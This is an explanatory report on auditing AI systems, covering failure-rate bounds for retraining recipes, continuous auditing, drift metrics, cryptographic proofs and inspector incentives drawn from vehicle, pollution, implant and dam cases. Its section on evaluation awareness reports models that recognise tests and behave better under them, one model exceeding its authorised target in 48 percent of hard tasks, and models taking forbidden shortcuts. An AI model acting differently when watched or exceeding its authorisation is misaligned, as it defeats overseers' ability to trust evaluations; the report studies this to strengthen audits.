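The bound first falls below 5 percent at 59 runs. Five successes in a row are weak evidence, because a recipe that fails almost half the time would still produce them in about one in twenty sets of five runs.

Choi and colleagues propose a "recipe card" that lists the pass mark, the acceptable failure rate, the number of runs, the number of failures, the resulting bound and who accepted the risk. The developer must set the first three before starting and must count every run, including discarded ones. With the 10 percent limits used in the study, a recipe qualifies after 22 runs without a failure or 59 runs with at most two.

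Only nine of the 36 recipes qualified. Choi and colleagues tested each rule by applying it to half of a recipe's runs and checking the approved recipes against the other half. Approved recipes failed too often in 48 percent of cases under the average rule and 0.6 percent under the recipe card. The recipe card, the stricter rule, also rejects some good recipes. A recipe with a true failure rate of 5 percent has a 43 percent chance of qualifying with 59 runs.

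All 59 runs took about seven minutes for the smallest model and 2.6 hours for the largest, which has almost 15 billion parameters. That is short enough to be practical for a company that fine-tunes a small model, but nobody will train a frontier model from scratch 59 times.

### Approving a model and approving its successors

A test of one finished model can justify releasing that model, but the next retraining run may turn out differently. To approve a retraining procedure in advance, as a change control plan does, the authority therefore also needs to know how often the procedure fails. Choi and colleagues point out that neither the AI Act nor the FDA's rules explicitly require this rate.

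The procedure's failure rate matters even if a provider tests every model before release, because no test is perfect. Suppose a release test catches 95 percent of failed models and passes all the good ones. If the procedure fails in 20 percent of runs, about 1.2 percent of the released models will be failures. If it fails in 2 percent of runs, that share drops to about 0.1 percent, roughly one-twelfth as much.

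A low failure rate doesn't make the release test unnecessary either. If 5 percent of retrained models fail, a company that retrains every quarter should expect a failed model about once every five years.

A failure rate measured on one dataset may not hold on another. One of the recipes in the study never failed in 59 runs on questions and answers, but when Choi and colleagues trained the same model in the same way on dialogues, it failed in 20 of 29 runs. Strictly, a provider that retrains a recruitment tool on the latest applications uses a new recipe each time. Waiting for 59 real quarterly updates would take almost 15 years, but the provider could run the procedure repeatedly on data from several past quarters to see whether the failure rate stays low.

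Providers would write their own recipe cards, so they could leave out failed runs. An auditor with access to the training data could check a card by repeating a few runs. If the true failure rate is 5 percent, two or more of five runs will fail only about 2 percent of the time, so that result would be good evidence that the card is wrong. Five successes would not confirm the card, as the table shows.

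### Models that recognise a test

All these comparisons assume that a model behaves in a test as it does in use. Volkswagen's programmers deliberately violated that assumption, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness.

*'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood when it was being tested, according to the system card Anthropic published in autumn 2025. The card for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted in Willison (2025), says that Anthropic withheld the full results of three invented scenarios, including one meant to tempt the model into blackmail, because Haiku had so often said that it was in a test. In June 2026 Anthropic added that Claude Mythos 5 did not always say when it recognised a test, so counting such remarks underestimates how often it does.

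Outside evaluators have the same problem. Apollo Research, which tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026, found so much evaluation awareness that low rates of misbehaviour did "not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment", as the news site Transformer reported. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator of another frontier model declined to give an assessment for this reason. An AI audit regime would need a rule for such cases, and the safest would be to withhold approval until an auditor finds a test that works.

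Comparisons between versions are least reliable when the new version recognises tests more often than the old one. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48 percent of cases when given a difficult or impossible task, and that Astra did so in none. But Astra also mentioned being tested much more often than Sol. Some of the improvement may therefore exist only under test conditions, and the two percentages don't measure how much.

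A small experiment roughly measured this effect. In November 2026, peralice gave two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable a task with a forbidden shortcut (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). In half of the comparison, the instructions began with a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark. The table shows how often each version took the shortcut.

| | No mention of a benchmark | Benchmark mentioned |
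|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |
| Apparent improvement | 23 points | 46 points |

An auditor who announced the test would have measured twice as much improvement as one who did not. The blogger calls the result very tentative because it comes from one task and a couple of days' work.

Anthropic looked for the same effect in the closely related Claude Mythos 5.2, using tools that read a model's internal state. It found that awareness of a test had shaped a choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts, up from 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic did not estimate how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even whether it made the model look better or worse.

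A model that thinks about how it will be graded could behave better or worse in a test than it would with a customer. As OpenAI notes, it may be wrong about the grading. For example, it might mistake a safety test for a test of obedience and follow a dangerous instruction that it would refuse from a customer.

There is also evidence that recognizing a test often changes a model's behavior little. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues, in which only five of 25 models showed a difference of more than one percent in how often they complied when they thought they were observed and when they did not. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that a model's remarks about being tested have little effect on what it does. The result for Fable 5.1 fits these findings,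 but the one for Fable 5.2 does not. Since two successive versions can differ this much, an auditor should measure the effect again for each version by running the same cases with and without signs of a test.

### Making tests look like ordinary use

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that measures how reliably a model recognises tests and how recognisable each test is, so auditors can drop the most obvious ones. Researchers with access to a model's internals, which auditors of hosted models normally lack, can also try to suppress its recognition of tests. Hua and colleagues (2025) did this with a model they had trained to behave differently under test, and it then behaved in tests as it did with real users.

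The auditor can test without notice by opening an ordinary customer account and mixing test requests with normal ones, much as the KBA buys cars to test. The provider then cannot prepare a special version for the audit, but the model may still detect that a scenario is contrived. Such tests can also do damage, because an agent that treats a test request as real may send emails or spend money. The auditor therefore has to set up harmless recipients and accounts that look genuine, which takes time.

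Rotating the test questions addresses a different problem, that a model may have seen them during training. After Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into attacks, OpenAI worried that this had happened and built a new version with only 20 items, drawn from flaws published between June and August 2026. By the formula for runs without a failure, even a perfect score on 20 independent items would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 14 percent. Scores on new questions also can't be compared directly with earlier scores, so the auditor has to run the old model on the new questions as well. If the model is hosted, the provider sees the questions as soon as the auditor sends them, so a secret set may be usable for only one audit.

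Developers can instead test models on tasks drawn from real use. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff's use of its coding agent, and Astra received about half as many warnings for more serious misbehaviour as Sol did. According to Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, OpenAI had found in December 2025 that models recognised tests based on real use far less often than its usual pre-release tests.

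But real requests contain personal and confidential information, and removing it costs money and can make a request look artificial. Outside auditors also depend on the provider to supply the sample, and it could choose easy cases. For one of its safety tests, OpenAI instead picks real conversations that its earlier models handled badly. This makes the test demanding, but its error rates don't measure how often the model fails in normal use.

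Rare dangerous behaviour may not appear in a sample. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 tasks, a random sample of 54,000 has a 58 percent chance of containing no example. Auditors therefore need invented scenarios for the most serious risks, even though a model may recognise that the scenarios are invented.

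## Continuous auditing between inspections

Tests run before each release cannot detect later changes. The model's inputs may drift, or the provider of a hosted model may change it without notice. Continuous auditing means measuring the live system automatically at short intervals and comparing the results with preset limits. A result beyond a limit triggers a closer examination, so if this worked perfectly, nobody would need to choose an inspection interval.

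In January 2026, the European standards organisation ETSI argued that a one-time audit is no longer enough for AI systems that keep changing through retraining and new data. Its specification TS 104 008, *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), sets out the steps of an alternative. The AI Act does not require companies to use it.

### From a requirement to a number

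A company using the method first collects the requirements that apply to its system from laws, standards and its own policies. It then turns each one into something that software can check. ETSI illustrates this with a hypothetical assistant that summarises customers' support tickets and might copy personal data into its answers or logs.

| Step | Support-ticket assistant |
|---|---|
| Legal sources | Data protection law and the AI Act's robustness requirement |
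| Quality dimensions | Privacy and accountability |
| Requirement | No readable personal data in answers or logs |
| Metric and limit | Personal data detected in at most 0.5 percent of outputs and log entries |
| Measurement | Software searches logs and sampled answers for names, email addresses and phone numbers |
| Frequency | Every week and whenever a new version goes into service |

In the sample report, the software flags 0.3 percent of entries as containing personal data, which is within the company's limit, so the assistant passes. At that rate, it would flag 300 of 100,000 entries, although the requirement allows no personal data. ETSI explains that a limit of zero is often impractical because detection software raises false alarms. The company must justify its limit by the system's use and level of risk, and an auditor should examine that justification at least as closely as the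 measurements.

The evidence from development includes training data samples, code and test results. Once the system is in operation, the evidence also includes the weights actually loaded, users' inputs, the system's outputs, incident reports and configuration files. An auditor could therefore see that an employer had lowered the cut-off in a hiring tool, even if the model was unchanged.

The assessment runs at a separate frequency for each requirement, and also whenever the company puts a new model into service. Events such as significant drift or a security anomaly can trigger an extra round. People approve the measuring method at the beginning and again after significant changes to the system, its data or the requirements. The word "significant" is about as open to interpretation as the AI Act's definition of a substantial modification.

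### Above the limit

If a result misses its limit, the system's conformity status must be revoked or adjusted. In a second invented example, a model forecasts sales for an online shop, and software checks daily whether recent data still resemble the training data. A drift index stays above its limit of 0.20 for three days and reaches 0.27. In the report of 7 August, the status changes to "non-conformant (temporary)", and the company has until 15 August to retrain the model and adjust how it prepares the inputs.

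The example includes no requirement that the shop stop using the forecasts in the meantime. Similarly, an engineer who finds a significant defect in a German car refuses the sticker but gives the owner time for repairs.

The value of the status depends on who grants it. In self-assessment, the provider reviews its own report and records the result. In a third-party assessment, an outside body receives the report and the evidence and reaches its own conclusion. An accredited certification body can also issue a "living certificate", which it renews or revokes as new data arrive. The provider is then liable for supplying sound evidence, and the certification body for applying the decision rules correctly.

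Practical experience with continuous auditing is still limited. *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI Systems* (2025) describes a proof of concept that applies only part of a set of guidelines to a system that answers questions about medical images.

### One drift alarm in numbers

The shop's drift index is the population stability index (PSI). The company sorts its data into groups and compares each group's share in the training data, q, with its share now, p:

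PSI = Σ (p − q) × ln(p / q)

The symbol Σ means that the company adds up the results for all groups. Suppose the shop sorts its sales into three price groups:

| Price group | Share in training data | Share now | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 30% | 0.102 |
| Middle | 30% | 28% | 0.001 |
| High | 20% | 42% | 0.163 |

The total is about 0.27, as in the sample report. ETSI cites a common rule that a value below 0.1 means the data are stable and a value above 0.25 means major drift.

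The index measures how far the inputs have moved, not whether the forecasts have become worse. The model may still predict sales of expensive products well. But if a competitor's sale halves demand in every price group, the shares stay the same and the index is zero, even though the forecasts are twice as high as they should be.

The index also fluctuates by chance, so the company has to decide how quickly to react. Suppose it exceeds the limit on 5 percent of normal days, on 20 percent of days after a small lasting shift, and on 60 percent after a large one. If a is this daily probability and the days are independent, the average wait for r days in a row above the limit is:

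wait = (1 − aʳ) / ((1 − a) × aʳ)

| Days in a row needed for an alarm | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after a large shift | Average delay after a small shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 days | 1.7 days | 5 days |
| 2 | 420 days | 4.4 days | 30 days |
| 3 | 23 years | 9.1 days | 155 days |

The three-day rule almost eliminates false alarms but lets a small shift continue for five months. If the company monitors 50 independent metrics, the two-day rule produces a false alarm about every eight days, though it looks like a good compromise with fewer metrics. Real data would probably cause more false alarms, because a holiday sale can push the index up for several days in a row.

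A full re-audit after every alarm would be too expensive, and staff who receive many false alarms tend to stop taking alarms seriously. The company could instead have an engineer investigate when the index exceeds the limit on a single day, and call in an auditor only if the engineer finds a real change or the index stays high.

### Outcomes that arrive a year later

A company that monitors accuracy directly has to wait for the outcomes. Instacart had them within hours, but a bank that counts defaults in the first twelve months of a loan has to wait a year.

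Suppose the bank replaces its credit model every quarter. The first loans approved with January's model have a complete record the following January, nine months after that model went out of use. By then the bank has also replaced three successors. If the record reveals a serious fault and triggers an alarm, the re-audit would have to find out whether the model's successors have the same fault.

Some outcomes are never observed. A bank doesn't learn whether the people it rejected would have repaid, and an employer doesn't learn how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. A hiring model can therefore look accurate among the people it selected while wrongly rejecting many others.

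Companies can use earlier signs, such as missed first payments, but these predict defaults imperfectly. An employer can calculate selection rates without outcome data, so it could update the impact ratio for women every day. But with only 50 applicants of each sex per week, it would need 46 weeks to detect a gap between selection rates of 40 and 36 percent, almost as long as the year between New York's audits. The tool's vendor could detect the gap much sooner by pooling results from many employers.

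### Certificates that depend on conditions

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining monitoring with ordinary inspections for developers of the most capable models. Independent auditors with access to confidential information would examine each matter as often as it changes. They would review governance, safety culture and security once or twice a year. Training runs, releases and incidents would each prompt a review. Software would constantly monitor what changes fastest, such as a hosted model's behaviour, settings and use. The interval formula for fixed inspections also supports checking faster-changing things more often.

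Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model. If a condition no longer held, the certificate would be downgraded or flagged until an auditor had reviewed the change. Anthropic's new safety filter for Claude Fable 5 would probably have triggered a downgrade or flag, even though the weights were the same.

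Brundage and colleagues admit there is no consensus on what should trigger re-certification, for example how large a change in capability would have to be. AI auditors have no equivalent of the thresholds that financial auditors use to decide which errors are material.

The gap matters less for discrete changes, such as a new version number, because software can detect them without a threshold. Facchini recommends that customers of hosted models treat a retirement notice, a redirect or a changed "fingerprint" (a code that some providers return to identify the configuration behind an answer) as a reason for a new audit, not as a matter for the IT department alone. Gradual changes in behaviour are harder to handle, because somebody has to set a threshold before a certificate can lapse automatically.

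The proposal defines four levels of assurance, with automatic downgrading listed at the third. In January 2026 it said the third level was not yet technically feasible and might be possible in early 2027 at best. At the second level, auditors would at least verify that the model they examined is the one in use. A first-level audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, and the top two levels several million dollars a year, so few companies outside the largest developers could afford them.

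Some reasons for a re-audit come from outside the system. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports on a workshop about models that estimate the risk of harm from AI. Participants disagreed about how often to update these models, but most thought they should be updated in response to important new evidence, such as a newly documented attack campaign, and not only on a schedule. A drift alarm could miss such a danger because the system and its ordinary inputs have not changed.

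### The monitoring duty in the AI Act

The AI Act Service Desk's current text of *Article 72* requires providers of high-risk systems to systematically collect and analyse performance data throughout each system's lifetime, from customers or other sources, so that they can evaluate whether it still complies with the Act. Where relevant, they must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. A vendor whose risk scores feed a hospital's ward alarm would have to examine both how the scores perform and how they interact with the alarm.

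The provider writes a monitoring plan as part of its technical documentation. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template. The Act therefore requires the measurements for continuous auditing, but Article 72 sets no limit for any metric and does not say when monitoring results make a new conformity assessment due.

Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* reports that the duty to monitor performance has applied to AI in products covered by EU safety law since 2 August 2026. But the requirements that providers must measure compliance against do not apply to these products until August 2028, so the duty can have little effect before then.

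### Who controls the measurements

Under ETSI's method, the provider proposes the metrics, runs the measuring software and supplies the evidence, even when an outside body makes the decision. The diesel cars in Volkswagen's emissions scandal also monitored themselves continuously, and their diagnostic systems reported no fault. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) cites the scandal as a warning that AI models could also behave differently under audit.

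Auditors can make such deception harder. For the highest levels of assurance, Brundage and colleagues suggest random samples of logs, protection for whistleblowers and records of computing power that would expose undisclosed training. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would count the refusal against it. When Balachandran's software compares model versions, it produces a record that a third party can use to recalculate the verdict. The third party can then detect a false calculation, but not false data entered at the start.

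Cryptography offers a stronger check. A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider prove a statement about a calculation without revealing the secret data in it. The provider first commits to one set of weights, w, by publishing a code that fits only those weights. It then proves that these weights turn an input x into an output y:

C(x, w) = y

Here C is the model's calculation, rewritten mainly as additions and multiplications. The auditor can check the proof without seeing w. A bank could use such a proof to show that a particular credit decision came from the approved model.

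Proving every answer would take a great deal of computation. Scaramuzza and colleagues recommend full proofs for audits on demand and describe less demanding methods for a constant stream of requests, including one that proves only a random sample. Suppose an auditor demands proofs for 1,000 of a million answers, chosen after the provider has committed to them. If the provider used a different model for one percent of the answers, the auditor would have less than a one in 20,000 chance of missing it. If the provider used a different model for only one answer in 10,000, the auditor would have a 90 percent chance of missing it.

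Even a perfect proof shows only that the provider carried out the stated calculation. A provider could prove 95 percent accuracy on cases it had picked because they were easy, so the auditor must also control the choice of cases.

### Failures that nobody measures

A metric can detect only the kind of failure it was designed for. Running OpenAI's release tests for GPT-4o every hour, for example, would not have revealed its sycophancy. ETSI also lets a company leave risks it has accepted out of the assessment, so an auditor needs to read the list of accepted risks.

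Developers often fail to record known risks, too. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 projects on GitHub. All of them showed some concern for matters such as privacy or fairness, yet only 118 of 5,733 calls to specialised software libraries concerned fairness, and the developers did not log fairness measures. These projects may differ from the systems of a bank or hospital, but without such records an auditor cannot reconstruct how fair a system was a year earlier.

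Foalem and colleagues propose a standard list of measures to log, including fairness between groups and between individuals. Their survey of practitioners supported the list, though only 22 people replied. Facchini adds that companies should measure a decision as well as any amount attached to it, because of shifts like the one between DeepSeek's models. Companies should also record the exact prompt and scoring rules, so that a change in the test is not mistaken for a change in the model.

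Even with better logs, systems still fail in unexpected ways. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to keep looking for new weaknesses without a fixed script. This work requires people with time to experiment, which is a reason to keep periodic inspections alongside the automatic ones.

### Personal data in the logs

Logs of a recruitment tool may contain CVs, and checking the tool for bias may require data on applicants' sex or ethnic origin. According to the training chapter *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a company that retires a system must find and erase personal data, including input logs, unless another law requires the company to keep them. European data protection law also forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary.

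In ETSI's ticket example, evidence is kept for 180 days, which is too short for systems whose outcomes take longer to appear. A bank that kept loan applications for only 180 days would erase them before it knew which borrowers had defaulted in the first year.

For many metrics the company can keep totals instead of individual records. The drift index needs only each group's share, and an impact ratio needs only the numbers of applicants and successful applicants in each group. But an auditor can't verify totals once the records are gone. The company could keep a small random sample for longer under strict access rules, or prove the totals cryptographically before erasing the records. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe an existing system that lets outsiders verify fairness measures without seeing the model or its data.

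### Lifts with sensors

Sensors in a modern lift can count trips and door movements and report faults to a control room, so a technician may arrive before the door fails. But a door sensor cannot show whether the safety gear would stop a falling cabin, and German law does not accept remote monitoring as a substitute for inspection. The Ordinance on Industrial Safety and Health sets the same maximum inspection intervals for lifts with and without remote monitoring.

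The ordinance lets operators of installations in places with a risk of explosion omit recurring inspections of certain equipment if they follow a maintenance plan that keeps it equally safe. At least every six years, an inspector examines the whole installation and judges whether the plan works.

An AI rule could follow this model by letting continuous measurements replace routine tests, provided that an auditor regularly inspects the monitoring system. The auditor could feed the system recorded data with a known shift and measure how long it takes to raise an alarm. A five-month delay in detecting a small shift, as under the three-day rule, might be tolerable for a sales forecast but not for a system that sorts emergency patients.

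## Who inspects, and who checks the inspectors

A well-timed re-audit can still be worthless if the auditor lacks the skill or the will to find faults. German inspection bodies therefore need accreditation and official permission, and they can lose both. But the owner or operator usually chooses the inspection body and pays its fee, which gives inspectors a reason to be lenient.

### Accreditation

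The table shows the three most relevant international standards that DAkkS, the national accreditation body, applies, with a possible use for each in AI.

| Standard | Applies to | Main demands | Possible use in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | Competent inspectors who are independent of the parties involved | Judging a hospital's installed system, including its settings |
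| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Suitable methods, reliable equipment and known measurement uncertainty | Measuring a model's error rate |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Bodies that certify products | Separate people for the examination and the decision, and rules for changes and withdrawal | Certifying a recruitment tool |

The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020 bars type A inspection bodies, its most independent category, from designing, making, supplying, owning, using or maintaining the things they inspect. A consultancy that had helped a bank build its credit model therefore could not inspect that model as a type A body.

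Certification bodies can do more than pass or fail a company. Under its certification terms, TÜV Rheinland (2025) can grant, refuse, renew, restrict, suspend or withdraw a certificate. It must refuse a certificate if the company has not shown by the time of the decision that the company meets the standard.

Bodies that audit management systems follow another standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. Since 2025, ISO/IEC 42006 has added requirements for those that audit AI management systems.

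Accreditation bodies re-inspect the inspectors too. The international standard for accreditation bodies requires them to reassess each inspection company within five years and visit it at least every two years. They also watch its inspectors at work. A change at the company can prompt them to look sooner. UKAS (2026), the British accreditation body, expects early notice of significant changes to a company's equipment, resources or procedures, including the introduction of AI into the company's assessments. An inspection company that begins to use a language model to read technical files therefore has to report it. The same reasoning would apply when the provider replaces the model.

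EU law allows each member state only one national accreditation body, which may not seek a profit or compete with the other national bodies. Accreditation bodies from other countries evaluate it regularly. A car owner who dislikes an engineer can go to another one, but an inspection company that dislikes a finding by DAkkS, the German accreditation body, normally cannot apply to a more lenient accreditor abroad.

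### Permission from the states

To gain a German state's recognition as a vehicle inspection organisation, a company needs engineers with a technical qualification and special training who have passed an examination. It must also check the quality of their work. The state supervises the organisation and can withdraw recognition if the organisation no longer meets the conditions. For lifts and boilers, the states' joint office in Munich authorises the inspection bodies.

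Voluntary AI seals involve no such official permission, and no authority has to act on them. A company that loses one can keep selling its product.

### What the owner pays for

German car owners may choose any recognised organisation to inspect their car. Many let their garage choose, and an engineer from the organisation visits the garage regularly to inspect customers' cars. Each organisation must charge uniform fees within a region, so it cannot offer a busy garage a special price. The inspectors do not repair the cars, so they have no reason to invent defects.

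Inspection organisations have a reason to keep garages happy. Suppose a garage sends 500 cars a year to one organisation at 150 euros each. The organisation would lose 75,000 euros a year in fees if the garage went elsewhere, but passing one doubtful car costs it nothing unless somebody finds out.

A survey by Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts*, found that 27 US states left vehicle emissions tests to competing private firms, 11 used state-run stations, one used both, and one had given a single private company a monopoly. Researchers have used these differences to study whether competition makes inspectors lenient.

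### The trial in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on this incentive comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports a two-year randomised experiment within the state's audit system, covering 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat.

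The control group of 240 plants continued to choose and pay their auditors. For the other 233, the experiment introduced several changes, which 3ie, an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes, describes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent agencies repeated some of the measurements without warning the auditor which ones.
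- In the second year, auditors also received a bonus for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant. According to Duflo and colleagues, the true figure was 59 percent. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Some auditors worked for plants in both groups and reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest people. Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut theirs the most.

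The Gujarat trial is especially useful here because better audits reduced pollution, whereas the Norwegian vehicle studies found that inspections improved cars without measurably reducing accidents. But the trial changed several things at once, so it cannot show whether random assignment, the central pool or the repeat checks mattered most.

### Emissions tests in New York and Chile

Vehicle inspection stations in New York State still had the incentive to please customers that was removed in Gujarat. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million emissions tests from more than 11,000 stations. Stations with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates. They were also more likely to lose customers whose cars they had failed. New stations used leniency to attract business.

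This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because stations choose where to open. But Bennett and colleagues point out that the price of a test was restricted. A station that could not compete on price could still attract drivers with an easier test. Germany's uniform fees prevent inspection organisations from undercutting one another for a particular garage's business, and the New York result suggests that such a rule can shift competition from price to leniency.

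Gujarat's reform also set a fixed fee, but combined it with random assignment of auditors, so a plant could no longer reward a lenient auditor by hiring them again.

Tighter limits do not solve the problem either. Pierce and Snyder found that when one US state lowered its emissions limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately. They also found that the number of results dropped abruptly at the limit, a pattern inspectors can produce by helping cars that would narrowly fail.

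Chile tested a more drastic remedy, giving each local market to a single inspection firm after firms had competed for the contract. Barahona, Montero and Skorin, in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities*, found that this lowered approval rates and vehicle emissions without making the service worse. They also found that false results appeared as soon as firms had to compete within a local market.

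When a competitor opened, the chance that a car at least ten years old would pass at the existing station rose by almost 10 percentage points. This estimate is based on more than 15 million inspections of such cars, with results compared for the same cars and stations before and after the competitor arrived.

None of these studies examined German inspectors. The latest TÜV figures show a 20.9 percent failure rate, but only repeat inspections by someone else would show how many vehicles should have failed.

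### The PIP breast implants

Two disputes involving TÜV companies concern both the scope of an inspection and the inspector's incentives. In the first, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical material. Several hundred thousand women worldwide received its implants. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, and a court later sentenced the company's founder to four years in prison.

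TÜV Rheinland was PIP's notified body. It examined the design documents and audited the quality system in eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all by appointment. During that period it did not test finished implants or read the company's business records. PIP hid the industrial silicone before the visits.

Courts have disagreed about TÜV Rheinland's responsibility. In February 2017 the European Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records, but had to take all the necessary steps if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. Four months later, Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected one patient's claim because nothing showed that TÜV Rheinland had such evidence.

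In February 2020, in a case brought by a health insurer, the same German court ruled that notified bodies can in principle owe patients compensation if they neglect their duties, and sent the case back to a lower court. In May 2021 the Paris court of appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent and liable to some of the about 2,700 women in the case before it. The company maintains that it did its work properly and that PIP deceived both it and the patients.

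The EU now requires notified bodies to visit medical device manufacturers without notice at least once every five years and test product samples during those visits, in addition to a yearly surveillance audit.

PIP, the breast implant maker, is the closest precedent for a provider that shows an auditor one AI model and serves customers another. If auditors had made more announced visits, PIP could have hidden its industrial silicone before each one. Auditors might have discovered the silicone sooner by checking invoices, much as they can use records of computing power to detect undisclosed training.

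### The Brumadinho dam

On 25 January 2019 a dam holding back waste from an iron ore mine collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil, and the mud killed 270 people. The dam belonged to the mining company Vale, and TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary had declared it stable in June and September 2018.

Brazilian rules already required a new declaration every six months, and the latest was only four months old. The subsidiary had examined the dam, its instrument readings and calculations of its stability. One danger was liquefaction, in which wet mining waste suddenly loses its strength and flows. The calculated safety factor against liquefaction was 1.09, meaning that the dam's estimated strength was 9 percent greater than the load. A panel of experts working for Vale had recommended at least 1.3.

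Engineers commissioned through Vale's lawyers later found that the waste had liquefied and that the instruments had given no clear warning. The inspectors' judgement about what margin was acceptable therefore mattered more than the date of their visit.

In January 2020 Brazilian prosecutors charged 16 people with homicide, five of them from TÜV SÜD, and charged Vale and TÜV SÜD with environmental crimes. A federal court accepted the charges in January 2023. The prosecutors allege that Vale turned to TÜV SÜD after another consultancy refused to confirm the dam's stability. If so, Vale switched inspectors, as New York drivers did when a station failed their cars.

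The municipality and relatives of victims have also sued TÜV SÜD in Munich, where the first hearing took place in September 2021. Accepting charges or hearing a claim does not establish guilt. TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility and says its declarations complied with Brazilian law and technical standards.

AI auditors have even more room for such judgements, because few AI rules set a minimum for any measure, whereas dam engineers could at least argue about 1.09 and 1.3. If a rule let the auditor's client influence the limit, the same dispute would be likely.

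### Three certificates for AI

The TÜV AI.Lab developed the TÜV companies' joint AI programme, which offers three voluntary certificates. *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm* (Hesse, 2026) describes what each one covers.

| Certificate | What the TÜV companies examine |
|---|---|
| AI Core Check | Basic quality and safety of systems outside the high-risk area |
| AI Risk Coverage | The risks of a particular use, and how the provider limits them, based on documents and visits |
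| AI Assurance | Selected properties of the system as well, such as how it copes with unexpected inputs |

Companies can choose each certificate separately, and the evidence they must supply depends on the use and its risks, according to *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb* (manage it). Only AI Assurance explicitly includes tests of the system's properties. After PIP, a buyer has good reason to ask whether a certificate rests on such tests or on documents and visits, because the label "TÜV-certified AI" alone would not show which.

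Three organisations tried the programme: the software company Phnx Alpha, the police of Baden-Württemberg and CoPilot Pflege, a project in the care sector. The final criteria are to incorporate the lessons from these trials. In September 2026 the TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen entwickeln Zertifizierung für vertrauenswürdige KI* still scheduled the certificates for the end of the year. By late November the start had moved to 2027.

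Hesse describes the certificates without mentioning a period of validity or a rule for updates. In an earlier presentation, *Prüfung und Zertifizierung von KI in der Praxis*, the TÜV experts Weindauer and von Janowski (2024) argued that frequent changes to AI systems require continuous monitoring and partial re-certification. Franziska Weindauer heads the TÜV AI.Lab, so the programme may come to include these measures, but the presentation does not bind the TÜV companies.

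The test requirements for an existing TÜV seal, TÜV Saarland's *Geprüfte KI-Anwendung* (2025), oblige the customer to review its assessment of the system's effects at planned intervals and after material changes. This is useful, but it is not a re-audit, because the company is reviewing its own work. A better certificate would name the tested version and settings, state an expiry date and require the company to report every replacement of the model.

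The joint programme also has rivals among the TÜV companies. Valve World Expo's *New TÜV SÜD Certification Mark for Low Risk AI* describes TÜV SÜD's own voluntary mark for low-risk AI, such as mobile robots that coordinate their routes in a factory. TÜV Austria's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* advertises another certificate, TRUSTIFAI. A company that finds one seal too demanding can apply for another, just as a driver in New York could try another station. Common criteria reduce this danger among the certifiers that use them, if their auditors apply them equally strictly.

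The TÜV-Verband supports its plans with a survey of 1,009 people, in which 55 percent said they most trusted independent testing organisations to test AI safety and 6 percent chose the manufacturers. This shows demand for independent examiners but not whether they would find the faults. Women who received the defective PIP breast implants also had reason to trust a TÜV company's certificate.

### The association's demands on frontier AI

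The TÜV-Verband wants more than voluntary seals. In September 2026 it demanded compulsory tests before release. It also called for stronger market surveillance, more resources for the EU's AI Office and for the AI Safety and Security Institute in Berlin, no further weakening of the AI Act, and international agreements that lead to binding safety rules. Its white paper with the TÜV AI.Lab, *Frontier-KI sicher gestalten*, also calls for building up testing expertise.

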